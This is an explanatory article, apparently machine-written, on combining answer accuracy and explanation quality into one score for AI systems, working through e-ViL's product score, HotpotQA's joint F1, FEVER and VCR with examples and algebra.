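# Scoring AI systems by multiplying task accuracy and explanation quality

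## Answers, explanations and the wish for a single score

Some AI systems return an explanation with every answer. People who evaluate these systems measure how often the answers are right and how good the explanations are, and they often want a single score that combines the two. One common method is to multiply them. *e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021), a benchmark for systems that answer questions about images, defines a system's overall score as its task score times its explanation score. The task score measures how often the answers are right, usually as plain accuracy, and the explanation score is the average rated quality of the explanations.

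Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough!*, use the term "explainable question answering" for the task of answering a question and giving an explanation that lets the user understand why the system chose that answer. Systems for very different tasks also explain their outputs. *Vichara* (2026), for example, describes a system that predicts how Indian appeal courts will rule and explains each prediction.

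### Three forms of explanation

The most familiar form of explanation is a sentence or two of free text. In an example from one standard dataset, the system is told that a man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck, and must decide whether it follows that a man is touching a truck. It answers yes and explains that leaning over the truck implies touching it. Kayser and colleagues describe systems of this type as two modules that receive the same image and text, one producing the answer and the other the explanation.

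Another form of explanation is a selection of supporting facts. For each question in HotpotQA, a dataset of 113,000 questions, the system receives the opening paragraphs of ten Wikipedia articles. Two contain the information needed for the answer, and the other eight are distractions. The system returns an answer and the sentences that support it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a HotpotQA question that asks for the area of the desert that Ghanzi is in the middle of. The answer is 900,000 km², and the supporting facts are that Ghanzi is a town in the middle of the Kalahari Desert and that the Kalahari extends for 900,000 km². A similar form marks single words of the input instead of whole sentences. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human-annotated explanations and sorts them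 into such highlights, free text, and structured explanations.

The third form is the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a language model writes before its answer. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, divide the exchange into a query, a trace and an answer. Because the trace comes first, it may have influenced the answer, whereas free-text explanations often come afterwards. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a benchmark of bioengineering questions by Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, the model first returns a single letter, then justifies or rejects each of the four options in a separate call. Ye and colleagues therefore call these explanations post hoc and do not claim that they show how the model reached its choice.

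### Measuring the answers

The task score for multiple-choice questions is simply the number of answers that match the answer key. Short written answers need a rule for near misses. HotpotQA reports both exact match, which is all or nothing, and F1, which compares the words in the system's answer with those in the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the system produced). If the reference is "900000 km²" and the system returns "about 900000 km²", exact match is 0, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

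Evaluators increasingly use a language model to judge whether longer answers are acceptable. *HippoCamp* (2026) gives the model the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and measures accuracy as the share of answers judged acceptable.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers about images without a reference answer. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when no explanation was attached, and 29.7% when the same answers came with a plain justification. They also accepted more of the right answers when a justification was attached, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points and the damage was easy to miss. When judges have no reference answer, as here, the explanation affects the task score, and the two measurements are no longer separate.

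Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a system reasons. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that many "reasoning" benchmarks in practice measure only answer accuracy, although a model can reach a right answer by recall or simple association. A fluent written solution can also contain bad reasoning. In *OMIBench*, Chen, Luan and colleagues (2026) had people review two strong models' written solutions to 100 olympiad problems, and the reviewers found logical errors in 46% of the key steps.

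### Rating the explanations

Explanations have no answer key in the same sense, and evaluators rate them in three ways.

**Human ratings.** Kayser and colleagues first have each annotator answer the question, and discard the rating if the annotator gets it wrong. The annotator then says whether the explanation justifies the answer, with yes, weak yes, weak no and no counting as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Three annotators rate each explanation, and the score is their average. In practice the scale's ceiling is below 1, since even the human-written explanations in the three datasets average roughly 0.76, 0.77 and 0.85, calculated from the reported shares of each response.

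Other evaluators judge explanations differently. The legal experts in *Vichara* rated them from 1 to 5 on criteria that included clarity and the link between facts and outcome. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), twelve participants ranked competing explanations instead of scoring them. Schuff and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers whether an explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct, and whether it helped them understand how the model came up with it. In *Explanation as Evaluation*, Groth, Cochez and colleagues (2026) list about twenty dimensions for rating an argument, with soundness and persuasiveness as separate entries. "Explanation quality" therefore has no agreed unit, and its value depends a good deal on how the question is worded.

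**Overlap with a reference.** Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a proxy score, an automatic substitute for human judgement. For supporting facts this is usually F1 again, computed over sentences. For free text it may be BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, or a similarity computed from numerical representations of the two texts, as in *BioEVAL*. But good explanations of the same answer can differ completely. In an example from Kayser and colleagues, the answer to "Is the girl happy?" might be "yes" because she has a big smile or because her team has just scored a goal. Neither explanation would score well with the other as its reference. Kayser and colleagues also compared automatic measures with human ratings on their datasets. According to Schuff and colleagues (2022), the best of the ten measures reached an average rank correlation of only 0.29, where 1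 would be perfect agreement. The choice of method can also change which model ranks higher. In *Vichara*, Qwen2.5-7B did better on the automatic measures, but the legal experts favoured GPT-4o-mini.

The third option is to have **an LLM judge** rate the explanation. In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), for example, the judge receives the question, the options, the model's chosen answer and its reasoning, but not the correct answer. It is told to ignore whether the chosen answer is right and to rate from 1 to 100 how well the reasoning supports it, deducting points for irrelevance, incoherence and claims the context does not support.

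Whether such judges match people, or the facts, varies a lot:

- *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested three judges on explanations of why a system had denied a request. An explanation counted as valid if changing the facts it named would actually get the request allowed. When the question was whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna rated a valid explanation above an invalid one about 97% of the time, and Qwen3.8-27B only 67%. The wording and order of questions mattered too. Luna's general "quality" rating was less accurate when it came in a call of its own than when it followed the more concrete question.
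- Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, had 19 students and three language models judge whether answers to mathematics problems were correct, given the justifications. Agreement between people and models was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), none of the correlations between three judges and a user study was statistically significant. On trustworthiness, two of the judges agreed closely with each other and the third agreed with neither.

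*XAI-Arena* (2026) summarises the wider literature more favourably. It reports moderate to strong correlations on many subjective tasks, but notes that results depend on the prompt and model. The safest reading is that an LLM judge can be good at a specific, well-posed question, and that evaluators have to check it against people or ground truth on the question they intend to ask.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and coupling

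A rating can be high for reasons that have little to do with one another, and three terms help to keep them apart.

*Plausibility* is how convincing a reader finds an explanation as a justification of the answer. "Ghanzi lies in the middle of the Kalahari, and the Kalahari extends for 900,000 km²" is a plausible explanation of the answer 900,000 km². *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that plausibility in this sense does not depend on whether the model was correct.

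*Faithfulness* is how far an explanation reflects what produced the answer. If the Ghanzi question had been in the system's training data and the system had simply reproduced the number, the explanation would be just as convincing but unfaithful. Schuff and colleagues (2022) make the same point with a thought experiment in which someone replaces the system with a different one and keeps the explanation. This can change the explanation's faithfulness but not its plausibility, since the reader sees the same words.

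Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility, and comparison with human-written references also tends to reward it. The same limit applies to an LLM judge that sees only the text. None of the three rating methods above measures faithfulness, so evidence about unfaithful explanations has to come from other kinds of experiment.

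*Coupling* is whether the explanation supports the answer given, right or wrong. If the system answers 900,000 km² and offers only the fact that Ghanzi is a town in western Botswana, the answer is right but the explanation has no bearing on it. Schuff and colleagues (2020) found similar failures in existing HotpotQA systems, which used facts they did not report and reported facts irrelevant to the answer. In one strong model, 11.6% of the answers lay outside the sentences offered as the explanation. A redesigned model, which could use only the facts it had selected and was trained to tie its answers to its explanations, reduced this to 1.0%. Coupling is weaker than faithfulness, because a module that writes a justification after the answer is chosen can support the answer without having played any part in producing it.

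### Why people want one number

A leaderboard ranks systems, but two scores per system do not always produce a single ranking. HotpotQA reports separate scores for answers and supporting facts but ranks systems by a joint score. Kayser and colleagues likewise wanted one score to summarise performance on both answering and explaining.

Developers face the same problem when they choose between versions of a model. One of the designs that Schuff and colleagues (2020) tried raised F1 on supporting facts from 79.3 to 80.1 but lowered F1 on answers from 63.8 to 60.0. A combined score settles whether that is an improvement, but only because whoever wrote the formula has already decided how to trade one against the other.

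A single score is hardest to avoid in training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward, and standard methods take the reward as a single number. Lee and Hockenmaier note that scores for reasoning traces are already used as rewards, and also to pick the best of several candidate outputs. These uses require a score for each output, whereas a leaderboard needs only one for the whole system.

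Some evaluators report separate scores instead of combining them. *HippoCamp* scores answer quality, evidence retrieval and individual capabilities separately to show where a system fails. El Kady and colleagues also report accuracy and reasoning quality separately, and their results include opposite changes that a merged score would conceal. Gemma-4-12B scored 91.8 on both measures in a text benchmark, but on the image version its accuracy rose to 98.6 while its reasoning quality fell to 82.8.

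### One question, four outputs

The Ghanzi question can be used to test any scoring rule. The four free-text outputs below were made up for this purpose. The wrong answer, 582,000 km², is roughly the area of Botswana.

| Output | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A: right answer, good explanation | 900,000 km² | Ghanzi lies in the middle of the Kalahari Desert, and the Kalahari extends for 900,000 km². |
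| B: right answer, poor explanation | 900,000 km² | Ghanzi is a town in the western part of Botswana. |
| C: wrong answer, explanation exposes the mistake | 582,000 km² | Ghanzi is in Botswana, and Botswana covers about 582,000 km². |
| D: wrong answer, persuasive explanation | 582,000 km² | Ghanzi lies in the middle of the Kalahari Desert, and the Kalahari extends for about 582,000 km². |

Each pair shares an answer, so accuracy cannot separate A from B, or C from D, but the explanations can. Both statements in C are true, and a reader who remembers that the question was about a desert can see at once that the system has given the area of a country. D has exactly the same form as A, and only a reader who knows the size of the Kalahari, or looks it up, will notice that D's second statement is false. C and D are both well coupled, because each explanation leads to its answer, but B is not.

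How an evaluator rates C depends on the question. A careful annotator will probably say no if asked whether the explanation justifies the answer, but has good reason to say yes if asked whether it helps to decide if the answer is correct. Zhu and colleagues base their measure of justifications on this second idea, counting a justification as good if it confirms a right answer or exposes a wrong one. By that standard, the explanations in A and C are good, the one in B does not help, and the one in D does harm. The table cannot show whether any of the four explanations is faithful, including the one in A.

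## How the product score is defined and calculated

*e-ViL* compares four systems on three datasets, and each system gets three scores per dataset. The task score S_T is whatever measure the dataset already used. For two of the datasets this is plain accuracy. The third, VQA-X, uses "VQA accuracy", which gives partial credit for an answer that only one or two of the people who labelled the question had given. The explanation score S_E is the average rating of the explanations that accompany right answers. The product score is then:

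S_O = S_T × S_E

On VQA-X, for example, the best system had a task score of 80.5 and an explanation score of 71.5 out of 100, and multiplying them gives 57.6.

Kayser and colleagues multiply the two scores to avoid favouring a system that produces a few good explanations but does poorly on the task. Suppose one system answers 20 questions in 100 correctly and its explanations for those answers average 0.9, while another answers 80 correctly and its explanations average 0.7. The first system scores higher on S_E alone, but its product score is 0.18, compared with 0.56 for the second.

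Following earlier work, they also assume that an explanation is always false if it justifies a wrong answer, so S_E can ignore those explanations. They call this assumption a simplification.

### How raters produce the explanation score

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rate each explanation on the four-option scale from no (0) to yes (1). For each pair of system and dataset, Kayser and colleagues chose 300 questions that the system had answered correctly. After they discarded unusable ratings, 264 to 299 explanations remained per pair.

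Different systems get different questions right, so the samples could not be identical. Kayser and colleagues shuffled each test set once and took the first 300 questions that each system had answered correctly, which keeps the overlap high. They did not use only the questions that every system got right, because this would bias the sample towards questions the weakest system could answer, and a future system might get some of them wrong. The drawback is that S_E compares systems on different questions, and a weak system's sample probably contains more easy ones.

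Each worker also rates the human-written explanation for the same question, without knowing which of the two a person wrote. This gives all the ratings a common reference point. It also allows a second scoring method, which gives an explanation 1 if its rating is at least as high as the human one's and 0 otherwise. A third method takes the median of the three ratings instead of the mean. The same system came first under all three methods, but the numbers differ, so product scores are only comparable if their explanation scores were calculated the same way. Replacing the human ratings with a combination of automatic text-overlap and similarity measures changes the scores even more, lowering the product on VQA-X from 57.6 to 36.5.

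S_T comes from the whole test set and S_E from a sample, mainly because human ratings are expensive. Rating one system on one dataset cost $108 to $117. Sampling adds some noise to S_E. With 264 ratings between 0 and 1, the standard error of the average is at most about 0.03, or up to 2.5 points of the product score for the best system on VQA-X. The actual error is likely to be smaller, but a one-point difference between two systems could easily be due to chance.

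### The product as an average over questions

The product has a second reading, which is often the more useful one. Number the questions from 1 to n. Let c_i be 1 if the system answers question i correctly and 0 if not, and let e_i be the quality of its explanation from 0 to 1. Then:

- S_T = (sum of c_i) / n
- S_E = (sum of c_i × e_i) / (sum of c_i)

The second line holds because multiplying by c_i removes the explanations of wrong answers from the sum, and the sum of c_i counts the right ones. When the two are multiplied, the sum of c_i cancels:

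S_O = (sum of c_i × e_i) / n

So the product score is the average of c_i × e_i over all the questions. A question's score is the quality of its explanation if the answer is right and 0 if the answer is wrong. If no answer is right, S_E is undefined, but the average is 0. Kayser and colleagues state this equivalence without showing the algebra.

Suppose raters score the explanations in the four Ghanzi outputs. Of the two right answers, A has a good explanation and gets 1, while B has a poor one and gets 1/3. Of the two wrong answers, C has an explanation that exposes the mistake and gets 0, while D has a persuasive one and gets 1. Then S_T is 1/2, and S_E is the average of the ratings for the right answers, 2/3, so the product is 1/3. Question by question, the four outputs earn 1, 1/3, 0 and 0, which also averages 1/3. The ratings of C and D don't affect the result.

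S_O in principle compares systems on the same questions, since every question in the test set counts for every system, whereas S_E compares them on different ones. Because S_O is an average of separate terms, c_i × e_i can also score a single output, which training requires.

The identity is exact only if every answer is either right or wrong. If an answer can earn partial credit a_i, the average of a_i × e_i equals S_T times a weighted average of the explanation ratings, in which the explanation for a half-right answer counts half as much as the explanation for a fully right one. S_E in *e-ViL* is an unweighted average, so the two readings may differ slightly on VQA-X.

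### What changes if every explanation counts

Evaluators can easily make a small change to this calculation without noticing. If they measure accuracy, have raters score all the explanations, and multiply accuracy by the average rating, they get a different number.

Suppose a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and its explanations average 0.8 in quality on those questions and 0.4 on the other 40. The *e-ViL* formula uses only the 0.8, which gives a score of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The average quality of all 100 explanations is (60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.64, and using that instead would give 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.384.

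The gap of 0.096 is the covariance of c and e, a standard measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. By definition, the covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, and those are exactly the two scores. Because c is only ever 0 or 1, it takes a simple form:

gap = S_T × (1 − S_T) × (average quality on right answers − average quality on wrong answers)

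In this example, the gap is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. The gap disappears if the system explains its right and wrong answers equally well, or if all its answers are right. For a given difference in explanation quality, the gap is largest when half the answers are right, and it never exceeds 0.25. It is negative if the explanations of wrong answers get higher ratings.

The choice of formula can change which system wins. A second system might also answer 60 questions correctly, with explanations that average 0.7 for both right and wrong answers. It would score 0.42 under both formulas. The system above scores higher than that under the *e-ViL* formula (0.48) but lower under the other (0.384), which also gives credit for good explanations of wrong answers, including persuasive ones like D. Anyone multiplying a published accuracy by a published average explanation score therefore needs to check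 first which explanations that average covers.

### HotpotQA's joint F1

HotpotQA needs a different formula because its answers and supporting facts can both be partly right. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, start from precision and recall and combine them separately for each question:

- joint precision = answer precision × supporting-fact precision
- joint recall = answer recall × supporting-fact recall
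- joint F1 = the harmonic mean of joint precision and joint recall

They then average joint F1 over all the questions. Their aim was to penalise systems that do badly on either task.

Joint F1 is calculated from the product of the two precisions and the product of the two recalls, so it can differ from the answer F1 multiplied by the supporting-fact F1. Suppose the reference answer to the Ghanzi question is "900000 km²" and a system returns only "900000". Its answer precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Suppose it also lists four sentences as supporting facts, including both of the correct ones, so its fact precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. Each F1 is 2/3, and their product is 0.444. But joint precision is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and joint recall is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so joint F1 is 0.5.

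The official formula can be read as counting pairs, each made of one answer word and one supporting sentence. The reference has two words and two sentences, which make four pairs. The system returned one word and four sentences, which make four pairs, and two of them are in the reference. Precision and recall over pairs are therefore both 2/4, and joint F1 is the ordinary F1 of the pairs.

Joint F1 is higher than the simple product if the answer and the supporting facts err in opposite directions, as in this example, where the answer was too short and the list of facts too long. It is lower if they err in the same direction. For example, if the system had returned "900000" and only one of the two supporting sentences, each F1 would still be 2/3 and the simple product still 0.444, but joint precision would be 1, joint recall 0.25 and joint F1 only 0.4. The two formulas agree whenever precision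 equals recall for either part. When the answer is exactly right, both equal the supporting-fact F1. Both are zero if the answer shares no word with the reference.

### Two formulas under one name

Work on HotpotQA from 2025 and 2026 uses both formulas and calls both of them joint F1.

Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025) use the official joint F1 in *Bactrainus*. Their system selects paragraphs, then sentences within them, and answers from those sentences. Its best version reached an answer F1 of 89.01 and a joint F1 of 79.70. The same researchers use the metric again in *XHotpotQA* (2026), a version of the benchmark that mixes 24 languages within its questions and evidence, and warn that joint F1 is not the product of the other two F1 scores.

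In *Compiled Memory*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) define joint F1 as the product of answer F1 and supporting-fact F1. They study a method that rewrites a model's instructions based on its past mistakes, and they chose joint F1 as their main measure so that a gain on answers could not hide a loss on supporting facts. With the rewritten instructions, GPT-4o's joint F1 rose from 48.64 to 51.80. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) also multiply the two F1 scores for each question, to test whether a prompt's wording changes how well answers and supporting facts go together.

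Either definition works for comparing systems within one paper. Comparisons between papers are less safe, because a table that put 79.70 beside 51.80 would compare two different quantities as well as two different systems. The error from the formula alone is probably small. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B answered 60% of the questions exactly right, and the formulas must agree on those. But published averages are not enough to convert one score into the other, because the conversion depends on the precision and recall of every question.

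The score also depends on whether multiplication comes before or after averaging. Kim and colleagues state that they multiply question by question and then average. Rhodes and Kang appear to do the same, since multiplying their average answer F1 of 79.27 by their average fact F1 of 63.18 would give only 50.1. Yang and colleagues' original system shows a similar gap under the official formula. In the setting with ten supplied paragraphs, its average F1 scores on the development set were 58.28 for answers and 66.66 for facts, which multiply to 38.85, while its joint F1 was 40.86. That difference reflects both the covariance between answers and facts and the different treatment of precision and recall, and these effects cannot be separated using the published averages.

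### All-or-nothing scores

If explanations, like answers, are only right or wrong, then c_i × e_i is 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise, and the product score is the share of questions on which the system got both right. HotpotQA has a measure of this kind, joint exact match, which requires exactly the right answer and exactly the right set of sentences. Nie, Wang and Bansal (2019), in *Revealing the Importance of Semantic Retrieval for Machine Reading at Scale*, write it as the product of the two exact-match scores for each question.

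**FEVER** (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to fact-checking. It contains 185,445 claims, and a system must label each as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to decide from it. For the first two labels, the system must also return the sentences that justify the label. The FEVER score counts a claim only if the label is right and, where evidence is required, the returned sentences include at least one complete set of it. The first system built for the task labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when correct evidence was also required.

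Claims labelled "not enough information" need no evidence, so e_i is automatically 1 for them, which has a large effect on the score. The test set has equal numbers of each label, so a system that gave this label to every claim would score 33.33% without finding a single sentence of evidence. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), the same group's report on a competition between 23 teams, includes a system that came very close to this. It placed 16th, with a label accuracy of 33.45%, and found a complete set of evidence for about 0.01% of the claims that needed one. Its FEVER score was 30.20%, nearly all of which must have come from claims that needed no evidence. It finished ahead of a system with a label accuracy of 55.42%, which scored 21.71%.

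Irrelevant sentences also don't lower a system's FEVER score, provided it stays within the limit of five sentences per claim that Nie and colleagues describe. The runner-up in the competition had an evidence precision of 22.16%, so more than three quarters of the sentences it returned were not in the reference evidence. A team with a precision of 92.18% came fourth because it found complete evidence for fewer claims. FEVER's e_i therefore measures whether the list contains the necessary evidence, while HotpotQA's exact match also requires that the list contain nothing else.

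Some of those sentences may still have been good evidence. After the competition, volunteers and organisers checked a sample of the systems' output for 618 claims and found 308 valid sets of evidence that were missing from the reference. An all-or-nothing score gives a system zero when the valid evidence it returned is missing from the reference.

**Visual Commonsense Reasoning**, usually shortened to VCR, turns explanation into a multiple-choice question. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) introduced it with 290,000 questions about film scenes. The system first picks one of four answers. It then sees the question with the correct answer and picks one of four rationales for it. The joint score counts a question only if both choices are right, so guessing gives 25% on each part but only 6.25% on the joint score. (*e-ViL* uses the same questions but has systems write their own explanations.)

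For these scores, we can calculate the covariance exactly from the published averages, along with the share of right explanations among right answers and among wrong answers. The table below shows the results for four systems. The two HotpotQA systems marked "all of Wikipedia" had to find the relevant articles themselves, and GPT-4o is the version with Rhodes and Kang's rewritten instructions. The VCR system is R2C, which the dataset's creators built, and its figures come from the validation set. All figures are percentages.

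| System | Answer right | Explanation right | Product of the two | Published joint score | Explanation right when answer is right | Explanation right when answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, HotpotQA, all of Wikipedia | 25.2 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 10.4 | 3.3 |
| Nie and colleagues, HotpotQA, all of Wikipedia | 45.3 | 38.7 | 17.5 | 25.1 | 55.4 | 24.9 |
| Rhodes and Kang, HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.9 | 32.5 | 21.4 | 23.3 | 35.4 | 26.9 |
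| R2C, VCR | 63.8 | 67.2 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 67.6 | 66.6 |

In the first row, multiplying the published averages would give half the true joint score. In the second, the result would be off by almost eight points. The covariance is large there probably because answers and supporting facts depend on the same search, so a system that has not found the right articles will usually get both wrong. GPT-4o received the relevant paragraphs along with distracting ones, and its gap is smaller.

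The gap almost disappears on VCR, possibly in part because of how the test works. The system chooses a rationale for the *correct* answer even if it picked another one, so a mistake in the first step does not carry over into the second. VCR also does not test coupling in the usual sense, because a system that chose the wrong answer never has to justify it.

### Graded explanations and other recent variants

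*PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark on understanding social behaviour in videos, uses a formula close to that of *e-ViL* but splits the explanation term into two ratings, one for how well the evidence supports the explanation and one for its logic. It multiplies the two ratings, divides by a constant so that the maximum is 1, and multiplies the credit for the answer by the result. A right answer gets full credit if both ratings are the highest available, and 1/1.44 of it (about 69.44%) if the explanation is informative but earns only a normal rating for evidence and an acceptable one for logic. It gets no credit if there is no explanation, the evidence is insufficient, or there is no logic to evaluate.

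*PsycheMME* calls the average unweighted credit the Raw score and the average weighted credit the Verified score. It also reports "credit retention", which is the Verified score divided by the Raw score. When answers are marked only right or wrong, retention is the average weight among the right answers, so Raw, retention and Verified correspond to S_T, S_E and S_O. With partial credit, retention is an average of the weights in which each answer counts in proportion to its credit, so Raw times retention still equals Verified exactly.

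The full benchmark averages over eight capabilities with equal weight, and covariance between Raw score and retention can affect the result again at that level. The two therefore also have to be multiplied within each capability before averaging. Suppose there were only two capabilities, and a model's Raw score and retention were both 0.9 on the first and both 0.5 on the second. Its Verified scores would be 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53. Multiplying the average Raw score by the average retention would give 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 instead.

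*JADE* (2026) evaluates long answers to professional questions. It has no answer key, and so no task score in the sense used here. It combines a score for reasoning with one for the reliability of the evidence, in a way meant to penalise weakness in either. Serious flaws subtract points, so the reasoning score can be negative, and *JADE* raises any negative value to zero before combining the two. Any product score needs a similar safeguard. If the reasoning score were −0.2, raising the evidence score from 0.5 to 1 would lower their product from −0.1 to −0.2.

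Some recent benchmarks add the two scores instead of multiplying them. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, human graders give up to 7 points for the process and 3 for the right answer, then subtract penalties for faults such as repetition. A solution with full marks for its process but a wrong final answer would get 7 out of 10 before penalties, compared with 0 under any of the product scores above.

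## What multiplication assumes and what it hides when one factor is weak

Kayser and colleagues multiply so that a system cannot win with a few good explanations while neglecting the task. Many formulas would prevent that, so choosing a plain product needs a fuller argument, which has four premises:

1. An answer and its explanation are each of little use without the other.
2. An explanation of a wrong answer is worth nothing.
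3. The rating captures the quality that the evaluator wants.
4. Both scales have a true zero, and equal percentage gains on them are equally valuable.

Premise 2 is the simplification *e-ViL* adopts from earlier work. Premise 3 fails if raters reward explanations that read well but do not show how the system reached its answer. Premises 1 and 4 are about the arithmetic and can fail even if every rating is perfect.

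### A right answer with no useful explanation

When accuracy and explanation quality are multiplied, a right answer with an explanation rated 0 scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Whether that is reasonable depends on who is asking. A lawyer who gets a predicted court ruling without reasons may have to redo the analysis before relying on it, so premise 1 is roughly true for that lawyer. But someone who only wants to know the area of the Kalahari gets most of what they want from the answer alone, if the system is usually right.

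The premise matters most when two systems have opposite strengths. A system with accuracy 0.9 and quality 0.5 ties with one that has accuracy 0.5 and quality 0.9, since both products are 0.45. Suppose instead that a right answer with no explanation is worth half as much as one with a perfect explanation, so that a right answer with an explanation of quality e is worth 0.5 + 0.5e. The first system then scores 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 and the second 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475.

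I doubt many users would be indifferent between these two systems, because one is wrong 10 times in 100 and the other 50 times.

 

Two systems with different strengths can have nearly the same product. Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training...*, tested a system called OFA-X with the *e-ViL* rating method. On VCR, a dataset of questions about film scenes, the version trained on that dataset alone had an accuracy of 71.2 and an explanation score of 68.9, while a version trained on all three *e-ViL* datasets had 62.0 and 77.3. Their products are 49.1 and 47.9, although the first version is nine points more accurate and the second scores eight points higher for explaining its right answers.

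Neither factor can exceed 1, so neither can be lower than the product. A system with a product of 0.81, for example, scores at least 0.81 on both measures. A weak factor can therefore go unnoticed when the product is middling, but not when it is high.

### What a point of accuracy or quality is worth

If one factor rises by one point and the other stays the same, the product rises by the value of the unchanged factor, which is S_E points for a gain in accuracy and S_T points for a gain in quality. A one-point gain in the weaker factor therefore always raises the product more than the same gain in the stronger one.

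For the system with accuracy 0.9 and quality 0.5, no improvement in accuracy could raise the product as much as a gain of 0.1 in quality. Raising quality to 0.6 lifts the product from 0.45 to 0.54, while perfect accuracy would lift it only to 0.50.

Suppose a system has a task accuracy (S_T) of 0.9 and an explanation rating of 0.5, for a product of 0.45. Raising the rating to 0.6 lifts the product to 0.54, which is what the formula's supporters want if the better rating reflects better explanations. But the developers could get the extra 0.1 from style alone, with smoother and more confident sentences that contain the same information. They could then even let accuracy fall to 0.75, raising errors from 10 in 100 to 25 in 100, and the product would still be 0.45. The incentive to polish the wording is strongest for accurate systems, because any gain in the explanation rating is multiplied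 by S_T.

Under Premise 4, equal *percentage* gains are also equally valuable, because a 10% gain in either factor raises the product by 10%. If a system has accuracy 0.9 and quality 0.5, raising quality to 0.55 gives the same score as raising accuracy to 0.99, which is 0.495. But the accuracy gain removes nine errors out of ten, which is often much harder and, where errors do serious harm, much more useful. Someone who thinks in terms of errors avoided will not accept that the two gains are equal.

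The rule that a point of accuracy adds S_E also assumes that the newly correct answers have explanations of average quality. Correcting one wrong answer adds only that question's e_i divided by the number of questions. If the remaining errors are on hard questions that the system also explains badly, fixing them will add less than the rule predicts.

### In *e-ViL*, the product ranks systems by accuracy

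*e-ViL* compares four systems, PJ-X, FME, RVT and e-UG. Kayser and colleagues built e-UG. In e-SNLI-VE, a system judges whether a sentence is true of an image, false of it, or impossible to determine from it. The four systems scored as follows, out of 100.

| System | VQA-X: S_T | S_E | S_O | e-SNLI-VE: S_T | S_E | S_O | VCR: S_T | S_E | S_O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 76.4 | 65.4 | 49.9 | 69.2 | 59.6 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 52.7 | 20.6 |
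| FME | 75.5 | 63.2 | 47.7 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 43.1 | 48.9 | 58.5 | 28.6 |
| RVT | 68.6 | 67.1 | 46.0 | 72.0 | 59.4 | 42.8 | 59.0 | 61.8 | 36.4 |
| e-UG | 80.5 | 71.5 | 57.6 | 79.5 | 68.9 | 54.8 | 69.8 | 65.1 | 45.5 |

e-UG comes first on everything. Below it, the explanation scores and the products often disagree. On VQA-X, RVT has better explanations than PJ-X (67.1 against 65.4) but a lower product (46.0 against 49.9). On e-SNLI-VE, the products put the other three systems in exactly the reverse of their explanation order.

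On all three datasets, the product ranks the systems in the same order as accuracy alone, so the human ratings of explanation quality, which were the expensive part of the evaluation, had no effect on the ranking.

On VCR, accuracy influences the ranking more than explanation quality does because it varies more in percentage terms. The best accuracy is 1.79 times the worst, but the best explanation score is only 1.24 times the worst. A product has no explicit weights, but it implicitly gives more weight to whichever score has the larger percentage spread among the systems being compared.

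Multiplying accuracy by an automatic measure of explanation quality can produce a ranking that depends almost entirely on accuracy. Across the six systems that Plüster and colleagues list for VCR, BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference explanation, ranges only from 78.4 to 80.3, so it has little effect on the ranking.

### Moving the zero of the quality scale

A percentage only makes sense on a scale with a true zero, such as weight. 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. On the *e-ViL* scale, zero means that every rater answered "no" when asked whether the explanation justifies the answer. An evaluator could reasonably decide that explanations scoring well above zero are already worthless.

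Suppose the zero moves up to some value z, so that an explanation score counts only for the amount by which it exceeds z. Each system's product then falls by z times its accuracy. PJ-X is more accurate than RVT on VQA-X by 0.078, so it loses 0.078z more than RVT does. Its lead is about 0.0394, and the two systems tie when

z = 0.0394 / 0.078 ≈ 0.504

With any higher zero, RVT is ahead. At z = 0.6, RVT scores 0.686 × 0.071 = 0.049 and PJ-X scores 0.764 × 0.054 = 0.041. Stretching the scale to run from 0 to 1 again would multiply both scores by the same amount, so their order wouldn't change.

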